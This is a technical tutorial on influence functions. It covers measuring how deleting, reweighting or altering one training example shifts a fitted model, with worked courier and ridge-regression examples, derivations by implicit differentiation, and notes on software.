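# How One Training Example Shifts a Fitted Model: Computing and Interpreting the Sensitivity

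## Choosing which change to measure

The influence of a training example is how much removing or altering it changes the fitted model. Analysts compute it to find recording errors, to see how much a conclusion depends on a few observations, and to trace a particular prediction back to the data behind it. Cook and Weisberg, in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, warned that a few cases can dominate a least squares fit, so that the model reflects their oddities more than the general relationship between the variables.

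The word "influence" covers several measurements, because an analyst can change an example in different ways and measure the effect on different quantities. These measurements often disagree.

### What fitting a model involves

A model is a rule that turns an input into a prediction using adjustable numbers called parameters. For example, a courier firm predicts delivery time by multiplying the distance by a single parameter, θ, the minutes per kilometre. The firm has records of four trips. Two trips of 1 km took 2 minutes each, and two trips of 2 km took 4 and 9 minutes. Each record is a training example, with an input $x_i$ (the distance) and a label $y_i$ (the time the model should predict).

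A loss is a score for how badly the model does on one example. For the courier it is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(y_i-\theta x_i)^2$. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest total loss, usually with a regulariser added, which is a penalty on the parameters themselves that discourages extreme values. The sum is the training objective:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,\ell_i(\theta)+R(\theta)$$

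Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $R$ is the regulariser, and $v_i$ is the example's weight, normally 1. The fitted parameters are the values training arrives at. When the problem is convex, meaning the objective is bowl-shaped, they lie at the bottom of the bowl. The courier uses no regulariser and gets θ = 3. The three ordinary trips alone would give θ = 2, and the slow trip raises the estimate.

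The gradient of an example's loss lists the loss's slope with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the example pulls the parameters the opposite way. At the minimum of the total loss, these pulls cancel. At θ = 3, the slow trip has a gradient of −6 and the other three trips have gradients that add up to +6. Without the slow trip, the other three would pull θ lower.

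How far θ then moves depends on the curvature of the objective, which is measured by the Hessian $H$, the matrix of the objective's second derivatives. The same push moves a ball farther in a shallow bowl than in a steep one. With many parameters, the bowl is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. An example that pulls along a flat direction has a large effect because moving that way barely raises the loss on the other examples. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) tested the effect of ignoring curvature. They trained a logistic regression (a model that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability) to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left the Hessian out of the calculation, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a given test 7, although many of those images in fact did harm.

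### Four changes to one example

The slow trip shows how much the result depends on which change an analyst picks. Each row below gives the result of making one change to that trip and refitting the model, starting from θ = 3.

| Change to the slow trip | Practical question | New θ |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Does the conclusion survive without this record? | 2.0 |
| Halve its weight | What if this record is less reliable than the others? | 2.625 |
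| Change its label from 9 minutes to 5 | What would correcting the label do? | 2.2 |
| Move its input from 2 km to 3 km | What would an error in the measured distance do? | 2.6 |

Deletion is the natural choice when you suspect a gross error, since a false record would have to be removed. It is too coarse for milder problems. Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, pointed out that deletion treats an observation as either exactly as reliable as the model assumes or totally unreliable. Often the concern lies in between. For instance, some measurements may have twice the assumed variance, which corresponds to a weight of one half.

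Cook also showed that deleting examples and slightly reducing their weights can rank them differently. He compared two cases in a linear regression, each of which would move the fitted values by the same amount if deleted. Reducing the first case's weight by a tenth from full weight moves the fitted values by about 10% of the full deletion shift. The same reduction for the second moves them by about 0.5% of that shift, and nearly all the movement comes as the weight approaches zero. Screening only by small changes in weight would therefore miss the second case almost entirely, even though it is as influential as the first under deletion.

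Changing a label means replacing the old version of the example with a new one. Koh and Liang model this by gradually shifting weight from the old version to the new, which works even when labels are categories with no values in between. This is the change to study when annotators make mistakes and someone will correct the labels rather than discard the examples.

Changing an example's input works by the same replacement. If the input is continuous and the change is small, one can also calculate which direction of change would have the most effect. This is useful to an engineer worried about a badly calibrated sensor, but also to an attacker. Koh and Liang used it to construct training images that look unaltered to a person but flip a neural network's prediction on a test image.

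None of the four can substitute for another, because an estimate can be unaffected by one change and still shift under another. The chapter *Influential Instances*, from a textbook on interpreting models, uses the example of ten people's incomes. If the highest earner made ten times more, the mean would jump and the median would stay the same. Deleting that person, however, generally does change the median, because the middle of the list moves.

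### Three things that can shift

After choosing the change, an analyst has to choose where to measure its effect. The parameters are the right place when they are meaningful in themselves, as a regression coefficient is to an economist. Often they are not, and it is more useful to measure the effect on a query, which is an input or output of the trained model whose dependence on the training data is in question. For a query, the analyst can measure the change in the model's prediction or its loss.

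A large shift in the parameters can leave a given prediction almost unchanged. Suppose the courier adds a second parameter, the extra minutes per flight of stairs, with a slight regulariser, and only one recorded trip involved stairs. Deleting that trip returns this parameter to zero. The prediction for a ground-floor address hardly changes, because it multiplies the parameter by zero flights. Shifts in different parameters can also cancel. If the firm enters every distance in both kilometres and miles, one distance parameter can rise while the other falls, over a wide range, without changing any prediction. For a small change, the shift in a prediction is the dot product of the parameter shift and the prediction's gradient with respect to the parameters. This is zero when the two vectors are at right angles, however long the parameter shift is.

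The loss on a query compares the prediction with a reference answer, so it can also stay the same when the prediction changes. Suppose a new 2 km delivery took 5 minutes. The courier's model predicts 6 minutes with the slow trip in the data and 4 without it. The prediction changes by two minutes, but the error is one minute both times, so the loss is the same.

The advantage of using the loss is that its change shows whether the result got better or worse. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) gives the usual names: proponents are training examples that improve the result on the query, and opponents are those that make it worse. The reference answer does not have to be the true one. An analyst who wants to know why a model gave a wrong answer can use that answer as the reference, and the loss then measures how strongly the model favours it.

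Older regression diagnostics differ in the same way. According to *Influential Instances*, DFBETA compares the parameters with and without an example, while Cook's distance compares the predictions.

### The leave-one-out effect

To judge any shortcut one needs a quantity that involves no approximation. The usual choice is the leave-one-out effect, the change in the fitted model when one example is deleted and the model is trained again. For the parameters it is

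$$\theta_{-i}-\theta,$$

where $\theta_{-i}$ minimises the training objective without the term $\ell_i$. Everything else stays fixed, including the regulariser. For a prediction or a loss, the leave-one-out effect is the value under $\theta_{-i}$ minus the value under $\theta$. The slow trip has a leave-one-out effect of −1 on the courier's parameter.

This number depends on the example's setting as well as the example itself. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the rest of the training set, the model's architecture, the training algorithm and even the random seed can alter it significantly. If the courier's records contained the slow trip twice, deleting one copy would lower θ by only 0.43, because the other copy would still raise it. A small leave-one-out effect therefore does not show that an example's content has no effect on the model. The group effect of deleting both copies (−1.43) is larger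 in magnitude than the two single effects added together.

Measuring every leave-one-out effect is slow because each example needs its own training run. *Influential Instances* describes a model that takes a day to train on 1,000 examples, for which measuring every effect would take almost three years on one machine. Doubling the data doubles the number of runs and usually lengthens each one. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that for neural networks with several layers, finding even one example's exact effect can be NP-complete in the worst case, meaning that no known method is always fast.

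### Where the shortcut came from

The method for avoiding retraining came from work on estimating the variance and bias of a statistical estimate. Statisticians do this with the jackknife, in which they omit one observation, recompute the estimate, and repeat for each observation in turn. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, observed that omitting an observation is the same as giving it a weight of zero. He proposed giving it only slightly less weight than the others and taking the limit as the difference goes to zero. This limit is a derivative, which one can calculate from the original fit alone. The memorandum already contains the formula for a model with one parameter.

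Jaeckel credited Hampel with defining the same derivative in 1968 under the name "influence curve". In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), Hampel used it to study how well estimators withstand small disturbances of the data. *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2021) traces the mathematics back to work by von Mises in 1947. It also repeats an earlier observation that the infinitesimal jackknife, the influence curve and the delta method are identical, though they were developed for different reasons.

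Regression analysts wanted a more practical way to spot observations worth a second look. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, introduced a measure of how much each data point contributes to the least squares estimate, and other measures soon followed. Chatterjee and Hadi (1986), in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*, complained of a "bewilderingly large number" of such statistics and argued that three of them, with some plots, would be enough. In his own 1986 paper, Cook doubted that the influence curve was much help for diagnosis, since one must first choose among its several sample versions and then choose how to reduce the result to a single number.

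Machine learning researchers largely overlooked the derivative until 2017, when Koh and Liang applied it to image classifiers and showed how to compute it without writing out the Hessian. They cite a textbook, *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, for the formula (Cook and Weisberg, 1982).

### Notation and signs

Write $g_i$ for the gradient of $\ell_i$ at the fitted parameters, and let every shift mean the value after the change minus the value before. The influence function is the derivative of the fitted parameters with respect to one example's weight, and it equals $-H^{-1}g_i$. Deletion lowers the weight by 1, which reverses the sign, so the first-order estimate of the leave-one-out effect is

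$$\theta_{-i}-\theta\;\approx\;H^{-1}g_i .$$

For the slow trip, $g_i$ is −6 and $H$ is 10, so the estimate is −0.6, while retraining gives −1. The estimate has the right sign but is too small in magnitude because it uses the curvature of the full data set, which includes the slow trip's contribution.

Published formulas often look different, but two adjustments reconcile most of them. If a source averages the losses, its Hessian is $H/n$ and its answer is $n$ times too large, so dividing by $n$ corrects it. If it reports the effect of upweighting an example rather than deleting it, changing the sign converts one to the other. Koh and Liang average the losses and report upweighting, so multiplying their parameter influence by $-1/n$ gives the estimate above.

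Some sources need more care:

- Koh and Liang fold the regulariser into each example's loss, so that deleting an example also deletes its share of the penalty. Their formula for replacing an example also carries a stray minus sign in front of $1/n$; replacement adds weight to the new version, and the formula they give for small moves of the input has the sign right.
- Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, use one weight per example, as here. They divide both the gradient and the Hessian by the number of examples, so the factor cancels and their deletion estimate needs no conversion.
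- DFBETA subtracts the new parameters from the old ones, so its sign is reversed.
- *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) puts a minus sign into the definition of its score, which therefore already points the way deletion does. It then standardises the scores across the training set. Without the original mean and spread, nobody can turn them back into the size of a shift.

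## Deriving the parameter shift by implicit differentiation

The influence function, $-H^{-1}g_i$, is the derivative of the fitted parameters. The courier's parameter equals the sum of distance times time, divided by the sum of squared distances. For logistic regression and most other models, the fitted parameters have no such formula, and a computer finds them by repeated small steps. They do satisfy an equation we can write down, and implicit differentiation finds their derivative by differentiating that equation.

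### From the optimality condition to a linear system

Let $t$ be the number in the data that changes, such as an example's weight, its label or one coordinate of its input. Write the objective as $J(\theta,t)$ and the fitted parameters as $\theta(t)$. At the minimum, the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta(t),t)=0$$

This holds for the original data, and it holds again for the altered data once the parameters have settled at their new minimum. The left side therefore stays at zero as $t$ moves, so its derivative with respect to $t$ is zero too. A change in $t$ affects the gradient directly, because the data differ, and indirectly, because the parameters move. The chain rule adds these effects together:

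$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}+\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\nabla_\theta J=0$$

The second term is the mixed derivative: the objective differentiated once with respect to the parameters and once with respect to $t$. It measures how fast the change in the data unbalances the pulls on the parameters, while the term with the Hessian measures how fast the parameters' own movement restores the balance. With $p$ parameters, this is a system of $p$ linear equations in $p$ unknowns. Its solution is

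$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\nabla_\theta J .$$

If $t$ is the weight $v_i$, only the term $v_i\ell_i$ of the objective depends on it. The mixed derivative is then $g_i$, and the solution is the influence function.

Koh and Liang get the same result by writing the optimality condition for slightly reweighted data and expanding it to first order around the original fit. They note that this argument is not fully rigorous. They assume that the reweighted objective has a minimum close to the original one, and that this minimum moves smoothly with $t$. The implicit function theorem gives conditions under which both assumptions hold.

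### What the implicit function theorem requires

The implicit function theorem applies to a system $F(\theta,t)=0$ with as many equations as parameters. If $F$ is continuously differentiable and its matrix of derivatives with respect to $\theta$ is invertible at a solution $(\theta_0,t_0)$, then for every $t$ close enough to $t_0$ there is exactly one solution $\theta(t)$ near $\theta_0$, and it is differentiable in $t$. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) gives the full statement. In a fitting problem, $F$ is the gradient of the objective and the matrix is the Hessian, so the theorem requires a stationary point (where the gradient is zero), a continuously differentiable gradient and an invertible Hessian.

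Without a stationary point, the formula still produces a number, but it no longer approximates the effect of refitting. If the courier stops training early at θ = 2.5, the slow trip has a gradient of −8, and the formula predicts that deleting it lowers θ to 1.7, whereas the true fit without that trip is 2. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) shows that the formula in this case follows a path along which the leftover gradient stays constant. The points on that path are minima only if the starting point was one. Giordano and colleagues had this problem when they clustered the activity of 1,000 mouse genes. Some common optimisers stopped at points with fairly large gradients, where the approximation did poorly, and a better optimiser improved the match with refitting considerably. Large neural networks also usually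 stop training short of a minimum.

A loss is not smooth where it has a corner. The median of 2, 4 and 12 minimises the sum of absolute errors, a loss whose slope jumps at each data point. Reducing the weight of the 12 leaves the median at 4 as long as any weight remains, so the derivative is zero. Removing the 12 leaves 2 and 4, whose median is 3 by convention, a change the derivative does not predict. The hinge loss of the support-vector machine also has a corner.

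The Hessian is not invertible when the parameters can move in some direction without changing the objective. If the courier enters each distance in both kilometres and miles and uses no regulariser, a whole line of parameter values fits equally well. The parameter shift is then undefined, although the predictions for new trips may still be well defined. A regulariser that penalises large parameters removes the problem by picking out one point on the line. Schioppa and colleagues suggest instead holding the parameters fixed along the flat directions and applying the theorem to the remaining ones.

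Schioppa and colleagues proved that an invertible Hessian at the fit is enough, without the convexity that earlier analyses in machine learning generally assumed. If the fit is a strict local minimum, the slightly altered objective has a strict local minimum nearby, and the formula gives the direction towards it. Retraining is not guaranteed to end there, however, because a non-convex objective can have several local minima, and training from scratch without the example may lead to a different one.

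### The same formula for weights, labels and inputs

To study another kind of change, we only need to replace the mixed derivative. For the courier, an example's gradient is $g_i=-x_i(y_i-\theta x_i)$. Differentiating it with respect to the label gives $-x_i$, which is −2 for the slow trip. With $H=10$, θ rises by 0.2 for each minute added to that trip's recorded time. Differentiating with respect to the distance gives $2\theta x_i-y_i=3$, so θ falls by 0.3 for each kilometre added. The table compares these estimates with the refitted values.

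| Change to the slow trip | Mixed derivative | Estimated θ | θ after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve its weight | $g_i$ | 2.7 | 2.625 |
| Delete it | $g_i$ | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Change its label from 9 minutes to 5 | $\partial g_i/\partial y_i$ | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Move its input from 2 km to 3 km | $\partial g_i/\partial x_i$ | 2.7 | 2.6 |

The estimate for the label is exact because the Hessian under squared error depends only on the distances, which makes θ a linear function of the label. The trip is 2 km long, so its predicted time rises by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 minutes for each minute added to its label. This rate is the trip's leverage. Changing the input raises the Hessian from 10 to 15, so θ changes nonlinearly and the linear estimate is slightly off.

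A categorical label offers nothing to differentiate, so one falls back on shifting weight from the old version of the example to the new one. The first-order estimate is then

$$\Delta\theta\approx-H^{-1}\left(g_i^{\text{new}}-g_i^{\text{old}}\right).$$

Koh and Liang stress that this approximation can be computed for a change of any size, but it is not accurate for every size. For the trip moved from 2 km to 3 km, it gives θ = 2.4, which is further from the refitted value of 2.6 than the table's estimate of 2.7. The two estimates differ because they get from the original data to the changed data in different ways. The table's estimate moves the input gradually from 2 km to 3 km, while this approximation gradually shifts weight from the original trip to the moved one.

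### Why deletion is an extrapolation

The theorem covers small changes, but deletion takes an example's weight from 1 to 0. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes deletion as a finite step along a reweighting path. The first-order estimate uses the path's slope at weight 1 for the whole step.

The exact shift is easy to compute for the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 12. The mean minimises the sum of half squared errors, $\tfrac12(y_i-\theta)^2$, and here it is 6. Deleting the 12 lowers it to 4, a shift of −2. To estimate this shift, we need the gradient of the loss on the 12, which is $-(12-6)=-6$, and the Hessian of the total loss, which is 4 because each example contributes 1. Dividing the gradient by the Hessian gives a predicted shift of −6/4 = −1.5, which is a quarter too small.

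If the 12 has weight $v$ and the others keep weight 1, the fit and its slope are

$$\theta(v)=\frac{12+12v}{3+v},\qquad \frac{d\theta}{dv}=\frac{12-\theta(v)}{3+v}.$$

At $v=1$ the slope is 6/4, or 1.5. As the weight falls, the fit moves away from the 12, so the numerator grows from 6 to 8. The 12 also contributes less to the curvature, so the denominator shrinks from 4 to 3. Both changes make the path steeper, and the slope approaches 8/3, or about 2.67, as the weight nears 0. The average slope over the whole path is 2, which equals the true shift.

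One can correct the estimate by leaving the deleted example out of the Hessian. Dividing −6 by 3 instead of 4 gives −2. This Newton-step estimate is exact here because the objective is quadratic. Another remedy is to keep more terms of the Taylor series in the example's weight. *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2019) develops this approach. For the mean, adding the second-order term changes the estimate from −1.5 to −1.875.

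Sources that average the losses describe deletion as a step of $-1/n$, which is small but removes all of the example's weight. The estimate's accuracy depends on how much of the curvature the example supplies and how much its gradient changes as its weight falls to zero. Having many examples helps because each then usually supplies only a small part of the curvature.

### From parameters to a query

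Let $q(\theta)$ be any smooth quantity computed from the fitted model, such as a prediction or the loss on a query. By the chain rule, its change on deleting example $i$ is approximately

$$\Delta q\approx\nabla q(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}g_i .$$

For the courier's prediction of a 2 km delivery, the gradient is 2. Deleting the slow trip should therefore change the predicted time by 2 × (−0.6) = −1.2 minutes, from 6 to 4.8. Refitting gives 4, and the 0.8-minute difference comes entirely from the error in the estimated parameter.

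The approximation can also go wrong in a second way when applied to a loss. If the delivery took 5 minutes, as before, its loss is 0.5 both with and without the slow trip. The gradient of that loss with respect to θ is again 2, so the formula predicts a change of −1.2. That would make the loss −0.7, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula treats the loss as linear in θ, but the step carries θ past the minimum and up the other side of the curve.

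Heo and colleagues separate these two approximations, one for the path of the parameters and one for the quantity of interest. They improve the second by adding the term $\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H_q\,\Delta\theta$, where $H_q$ is the Hessian of $q$. In the courier's case, this gives a loss of 0.02, which is at least possible but still far from 0.5 because the estimated shift in θ is too small.

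When the query is the training example itself, the result is its self-influence. The formula becomes

$$g_i^{\top}H^{-1}g_i ,$$

the estimated rise in the example's own loss when the model no longer trains on it. At a minimum with an invertible Hessian this is never negative, since removing an example cannot make the model fit it better there. For the 12 in the list of four numbers, self-influence is 36/4 = 9. The actual rise is 14, from 18 to 32.

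Self-influence depends on both an example's loss and the direction of its pull. Among examples with the same loss, those that pull along flat directions score higher. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails between spam and not spam, then used self-influence to look for the wrong labels. They simulated a reviewer who checks emails one by one and corrects any flipped label. Starting with the highest self-influence repaired the data with fewer checks than starting with the highest training loss or checking at random. A high score is a reason to check an example, but it doesn't prove the label is wrong, since a correctly labeled but unusual email can score just as high.

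### How the error shrinks as data are added

For a mean of $n$ numbers, with $\bar y$ as the mean, the exact and estimated shifts are

$$-\frac{y_i-\bar y}{n-1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\frac{y_i-\bar y}{n}.$$

The estimate falls short of the true shift by a fraction $1/n$, which is 25% for four numbers and 1% for a hundred. The absolute error is $|y_i-\bar y|/(n(n-1))$, so for a typical example the error shrinks like $1/n^2$ while the shift shrinks like $1/n$. *Variance Inference Beyond the Sandwich for Asymptotically Linear Estimators with Second-Order Remainders* (2026) derives the same identity for estimators that behave approximately like averages, with an extra term for their departure from an exact average.

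These rates describe what happens as $n$ grows, whereas an analyst has one data set of a fixed size. Giordano and colleagues proved a bound for that situation. It applies to any reweighting of the data, of which deletion is one case, and it rests on these assumptions:

- Each example's gradient is continuously differentiable over a bounded region of possible parameter values.
- The Hessian is invertible everywhere in that region, and its inverse never exceeds a fixed size.
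- The squared gradients and squared second derivatives, averaged over the examples, stay below fixed limits.
- Near the fit, the second derivatives change at most in proportion to the distance the parameters move.
- The average squared weight stays below a fixed limit.

The accuracy then depends on δ, an upper bound on how much the reweighting changes the average gradient and the average Hessian anywhere in the region. If δ is small enough, the error in the parameters is at most a constant times δ². The constants depend on the observed data rather than on a hypothetical infinite population, so an analyst can in principle calculate them.

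When one example is deleted, δ is of the order of the largest gradient or second derivative divided by $n$. If both stay below a fixed limit as data are added, the error is of order $1/n^2$. Earlier statistical work required such a limit, but it often does not exist. Even for the mean of normally distributed numbers, the largest gradient keeps growing, because more data bring more extreme values. Giordano and colleagues need only the averages to stay bounded, and this weaker assumption guarantees an error of order $1/n$. A typical example's effect is also of order $1/n$, so this guarantee does not establish that the percentage error in its estimated effect is small.

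The assumption about the Hessian is the hardest to meet outside convex problems, because it must hold throughout the region, not just at the fitted parameters. δ can also be large even when everything else is well behaved. If a reweighting puts all the weight on one example, δ need not shrink as $n$ grows.

Giordano and colleagues also simulated logistic regression and Poisson regression (a model for counts), each with 100 coefficients. They used the approximation to estimate the average loss on left-out examples and compared this estimate with the result of refitting. Over 50 simulated data sets, the estimate was consistently too low, though the error was small compared with the improvement over using the training loss. The approximation errs in the same direction for the mean, because it does not move the fit far enough from the omitted number.

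All of this assumes that the number of parameters stays modest as $n$ grows. If the two grow together, each example can still contribute a substantial share of the curvature along its own direction, and the percentage error may not vanish as the data set grows. The leave-one-out formula in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) therefore uses the Hessian without the deleted example.

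### Solving the system in software

Automatic differentiation software computes derivatives by breaking a program into elementary operations and applying the chain rule to each. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains that the minimiser of an objective does not decompose into such operations. The software therefore cannot differentiate it directly. One workaround is unrolling, in which the software treats every step of the optimiser as part of the program and differentiates through them all. In the usual backward mode, the software must store information about each step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. The analyst may also have to rewrite the optimiser in a form the software can handle.

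*Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation* (Blondel, Berthet and colleagues, 2021) avoids both problems. The user supplies any solver, along with a function $F$ that is zero at the solution. For a smooth objective without constraints, $F$ is the gradient, which the software can derive from the objective. Once the solver has finished, the software differentiates $F$ with respect to the parameters and the data, and solves the linear system derived above. The result doesn't depend on how the solver reached the minimum. The paper's worked example differentiates the ridge regression solution with respect to the strength of the penalty. If the weights $v_1,\dots,v_n$ are the inputs instead, the same code returns the influence function of every example.

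Working forward from the training data takes a separate linear solve for each example, while working backward from a query takes only one, for the vector $u$ that satisfies $Hu=\nabla q$. The dot product of $u$ with each $g_i$ then gives the estimated effect of deleting that example. The same $u$ also works for changes to labels and inputs, since these alter only the mixed derivative.

The software does not need to write out the Hessian either. Methods such as conjugate gradients solve the system using only products of the Hessian with a vector, which automatic differentiation supplies. This can save a lot of computation, because the Hessian is often the most demanding part. In the gene study by Giordano and colleagues, which had about 39,000 parameters, fitting the model took about 42 seconds and computing the Hessian took about 360. Computing it was feasible only because most of its entries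 were zero. Once the inverse was available, each further estimate was nearly instantaneous.

A solver never reaches the minimum exactly, so the derivative computed from its solution is slightly off. Blondel and colleagues proved that, under suitable smoothness conditions, the error in the derivative is at most a constant times the distance between the approximate solution and the true one. In a ridge regression on diabetes data, the measured error closely followed this bound, while unrolling gave a much larger error for a solution of similar accuracy. When used to construct a small artificial training set of digit images, implicit differentiation was four times faster than unrolling with the same solver.

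Implicit differentiation is the default in *Optimistix* (2024), an optimisation library for JAX, the numerical computing system that Blondel and colleagues used. Their own library, JAXopt, is in maintenance mode while its developers merge it into the Optax library. The analyst still has to check the conditions when using these tools. According to its documentation, JAX's root-finding routine assumes that the solver has returned an exact solution and does not verify this. If the fit stopped early, the routine still returns a derivative without a warning, so it is worth computing the size of the remaining gradient first.

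## Computing exact shifts in ridge regression

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large parameters. Its objective is quadratic, so its curvature is the same everywhere and the Newton-step estimate is exact, as *Optimizing Approximate Leave-one-out Cross-validation to Tune Hyperparameters* (2020) points out. Comparing the exact shift with the first-order estimate shows that the first-order estimate leaves out a single number for each example.

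### The objective and four data points

The training objective is half the squared errors plus half λ times the squared parameters:

$$J(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-x_i^{\top}\theta)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ lists the input values (features) of example $i$, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Let $X$ be the matrix with the inputs as rows and $y$ the vector of labels. Setting the gradient to zero gives

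$$\theta=H^{-1}X^{\top}y,\qquad H=X^{\top}X+\lambda I .$$

The penalty adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so $H$ is invertible for any positive λ, even with more parameters than examples. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) omits the two factors of 1/2 from the objective, which doubles both the gradient and the Hessian and leaves the solution and all the shifts unchanged. When a source averages the squared errors, as *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) does, $n\lambda$ replaces the λ used here, so refitting with one example fewer also weakens the penalty slightly. The formulas below keep the total penalty fixed.

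This example uses one feature, no intercept, λ = 1 and the points (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (5,1). The first three lie on the line $y=x$, and the fourth lies far below it. The squared inputs add up to 39, so $H=39+λ=40$. The products of input and label add up to 19, so the slope is 19/40 = 0.475.

Deleting (5,1) subtracts 5 from the sum of products and 25 from the Hessian. The slope becomes 14/15 = 0.933, a shift of +0.458. The first-order estimate is +0.172, a little more than a third of the exact shift.

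### From the first-order estimate to the exact shift

Write $e_i=y_i-x_i^{\top}\theta$ for the residual, the label minus the fitted value. The example's gradient is $g_i=-x_ie_i$, and its loss contributes $x_ix_i^{\top}$ to the Hessian. At the fitted parameters the full gradient is zero, so the gradient of the objective without example $i$ is $-g_i$. One Newton step from there leads to the new minimum:

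$$\theta_{-i}-\theta=(H-x_ix_i^{\top})^{-1}g_i$$

Used directly, this formula needs a new matrix inverse for every example. The Sherman-Morrison identity supplies each one from the inverse we already have:

$$(H-x_ix_i^{\top})^{-1}=H^{-1}+\frac{H^{-1}x_ix_i^{\top}H^{-1}}{1-h_i},\qquad h_i=x_i^{\top}H^{-1}x_i$$

Multiply both sides by $x_i$. The fraction becomes $H^{-1}x_i$ times $h_i/(1-h_i)$, and adding the first term gives $H^{-1}x_i/(1-h_i)$. Since $g_i$ is a multiple of $x_i$, the exact shift is

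$$\theta_{-i}-\theta=\frac{H^{-1}g_i}{1-h_i}=-\frac{H^{-1}x_i\,e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

This is the first-order estimate divided by $1-h_i$. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the same formula, and *Designing for Prediction* (2026) proves it for a more general penalty when $h_i$ is below 1. This condition always holds when λ is positive for every parameter. For (5,1), $h_i$ is 25/40 = 0.625, and dividing 0.172 by 0.375 gives the exact shift, 0.458.

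A second derivation, which Hastie credits to Golub and colleagues (1979), shows where the division comes from. Fitting the other three points without (5,1) gives a line with slope 0.933, which predicts 4.667 at $x=5$. Adding a point at (5, 4.667) leaves the slope unchanged because the point has no error on that line. Deleting (5,1) therefore has the same effect as changing its label from 1 to 4.667. Each unit added to that label raises the slope by 5/40 = 0.125, so adding 3.667 raises it by 3.667 × 0.125 = 0.458.

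The first-order estimate corresponds to a smaller relabelling. It raises the label by 1.375, just enough to reach the original line. But raising the label also raises the line at that point, by 0.625 of the amount, which opens a new gap. Closing that gap raises the line again, and so on. The total rise in the label is

$$1.375\,(1+0.625+0.625^2+\dots)=\frac{1.375}{1-0.625}=3.667 .$$

### Leverage and residual

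The number $h_i$ is the example's leverage, the rate at which the fitted value at example $i$ changes with that example's label. It depends on the inputs and λ but not on any label. With one feature, it is also the example's share of the curvature. *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter* (Hellton, Lingjærde and De Bin, 2019) describes high-leverage observations as typically having extreme inputs with few neighbours, so that the fitted model passes close to them.

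| Point | Leverage | Residual | First-order estimate | Exact shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.025 | 0.525 | −0.0131 | −0.0135 |
| (2,2) | 0.100 | 1.050 | −0.0525 | −0.0583 |
| (3,3) | 0.225 | 1.575 | −0.118 | −0.152 |
| (5,1) | 0.625 | −1.375 | +0.172 | +0.458 |

The first-order estimate is 2.5% too small for (1,1) and 62.5% too small for (5,1). The proportional shortfall always equals the example's leverage, so the estimate is least accurate for the examples most able to move the fit, and it can rank examples wrongly when their leverages differ.

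The point (3,3) has the largest residual, but deleting (5,1) moves the slope three times as far as deleting (3,3) does. Choosing the point with the largest residual would therefore miss the one that affects the slope more. The outlying point, (5,1), has pulled the line towards itself, which shrinks its own residual and enlarges the residuals of the points that agree with one another.

Leverage alone doesn't move the fit either. If the fourth point were (5, 4.667), its leverage would still be 0.625, but its residual would be zero and deleting it would change nothing. Conversely, a point at $x=0$ with a label of 100 has a residual of 100 but no leverage. It cannot affect the line, which passes through the origin whatever its slope.

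With several features, an example can have high leverage if its combination of values is unusual, even when no single value is extreme. In the extreme case, a feature is non-zero in only one example. Without a penalty, that example has a leverage of 1, the model fits it perfectly, and deleting it leaves the feature's coefficient undetermined, so the deletion formula gives 0/0.

### Changing the weight, label or input instead

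The same algebra gives the exact shift when an analyst reduces an example's weight by a fraction $\epsilon$ rather than removing it. Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, derive

$$\theta(\epsilon)-\theta=H^{-1}g_i\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon h_i}.$$

Halving the weight of (5,1) moves the slope by 0.125, to 0.6, and removing the remaining half moves it by another 0.333. Reducing the weight by a tenth produces only 4% of the deletion shift, compared with almost exactly 10% for an example with negligible leverage. High leverage made the second case in Cook's comparison, described earlier, look harmless under a small change in weight.

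The derivative of the parameters with respect to example $i$'s label is $H^{-1}x_i$. For the last point, this is the 0.125 used above, so correcting its label from 1 to 5 would raise the slope by exactly 0.5, to 0.975.

Moving the input has two effects, which appear as separate terms in the derivative:

$$\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial x_i}=H^{-1}\left(e_iI-x_i\theta^{\top}\right)$$

The first term is the change in how strongly the example's existing residual affects each parameter. The second arises because changing the input changes the model's prediction, and therefore the residual. For the last point, the two terms add up to (−1.375 − 2.375)/40 = −0.094, so moving its input from 5 to 4 should raise the slope to about 0.569. Refitting gives 0.581.

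### Scaling the shift

A shift of 0.458 in a slope is hard to interpret without a scale. The classic regression diagnostics divide the deletion shift by a measure of noise. They differ in which shift they use and how they estimate the noise.

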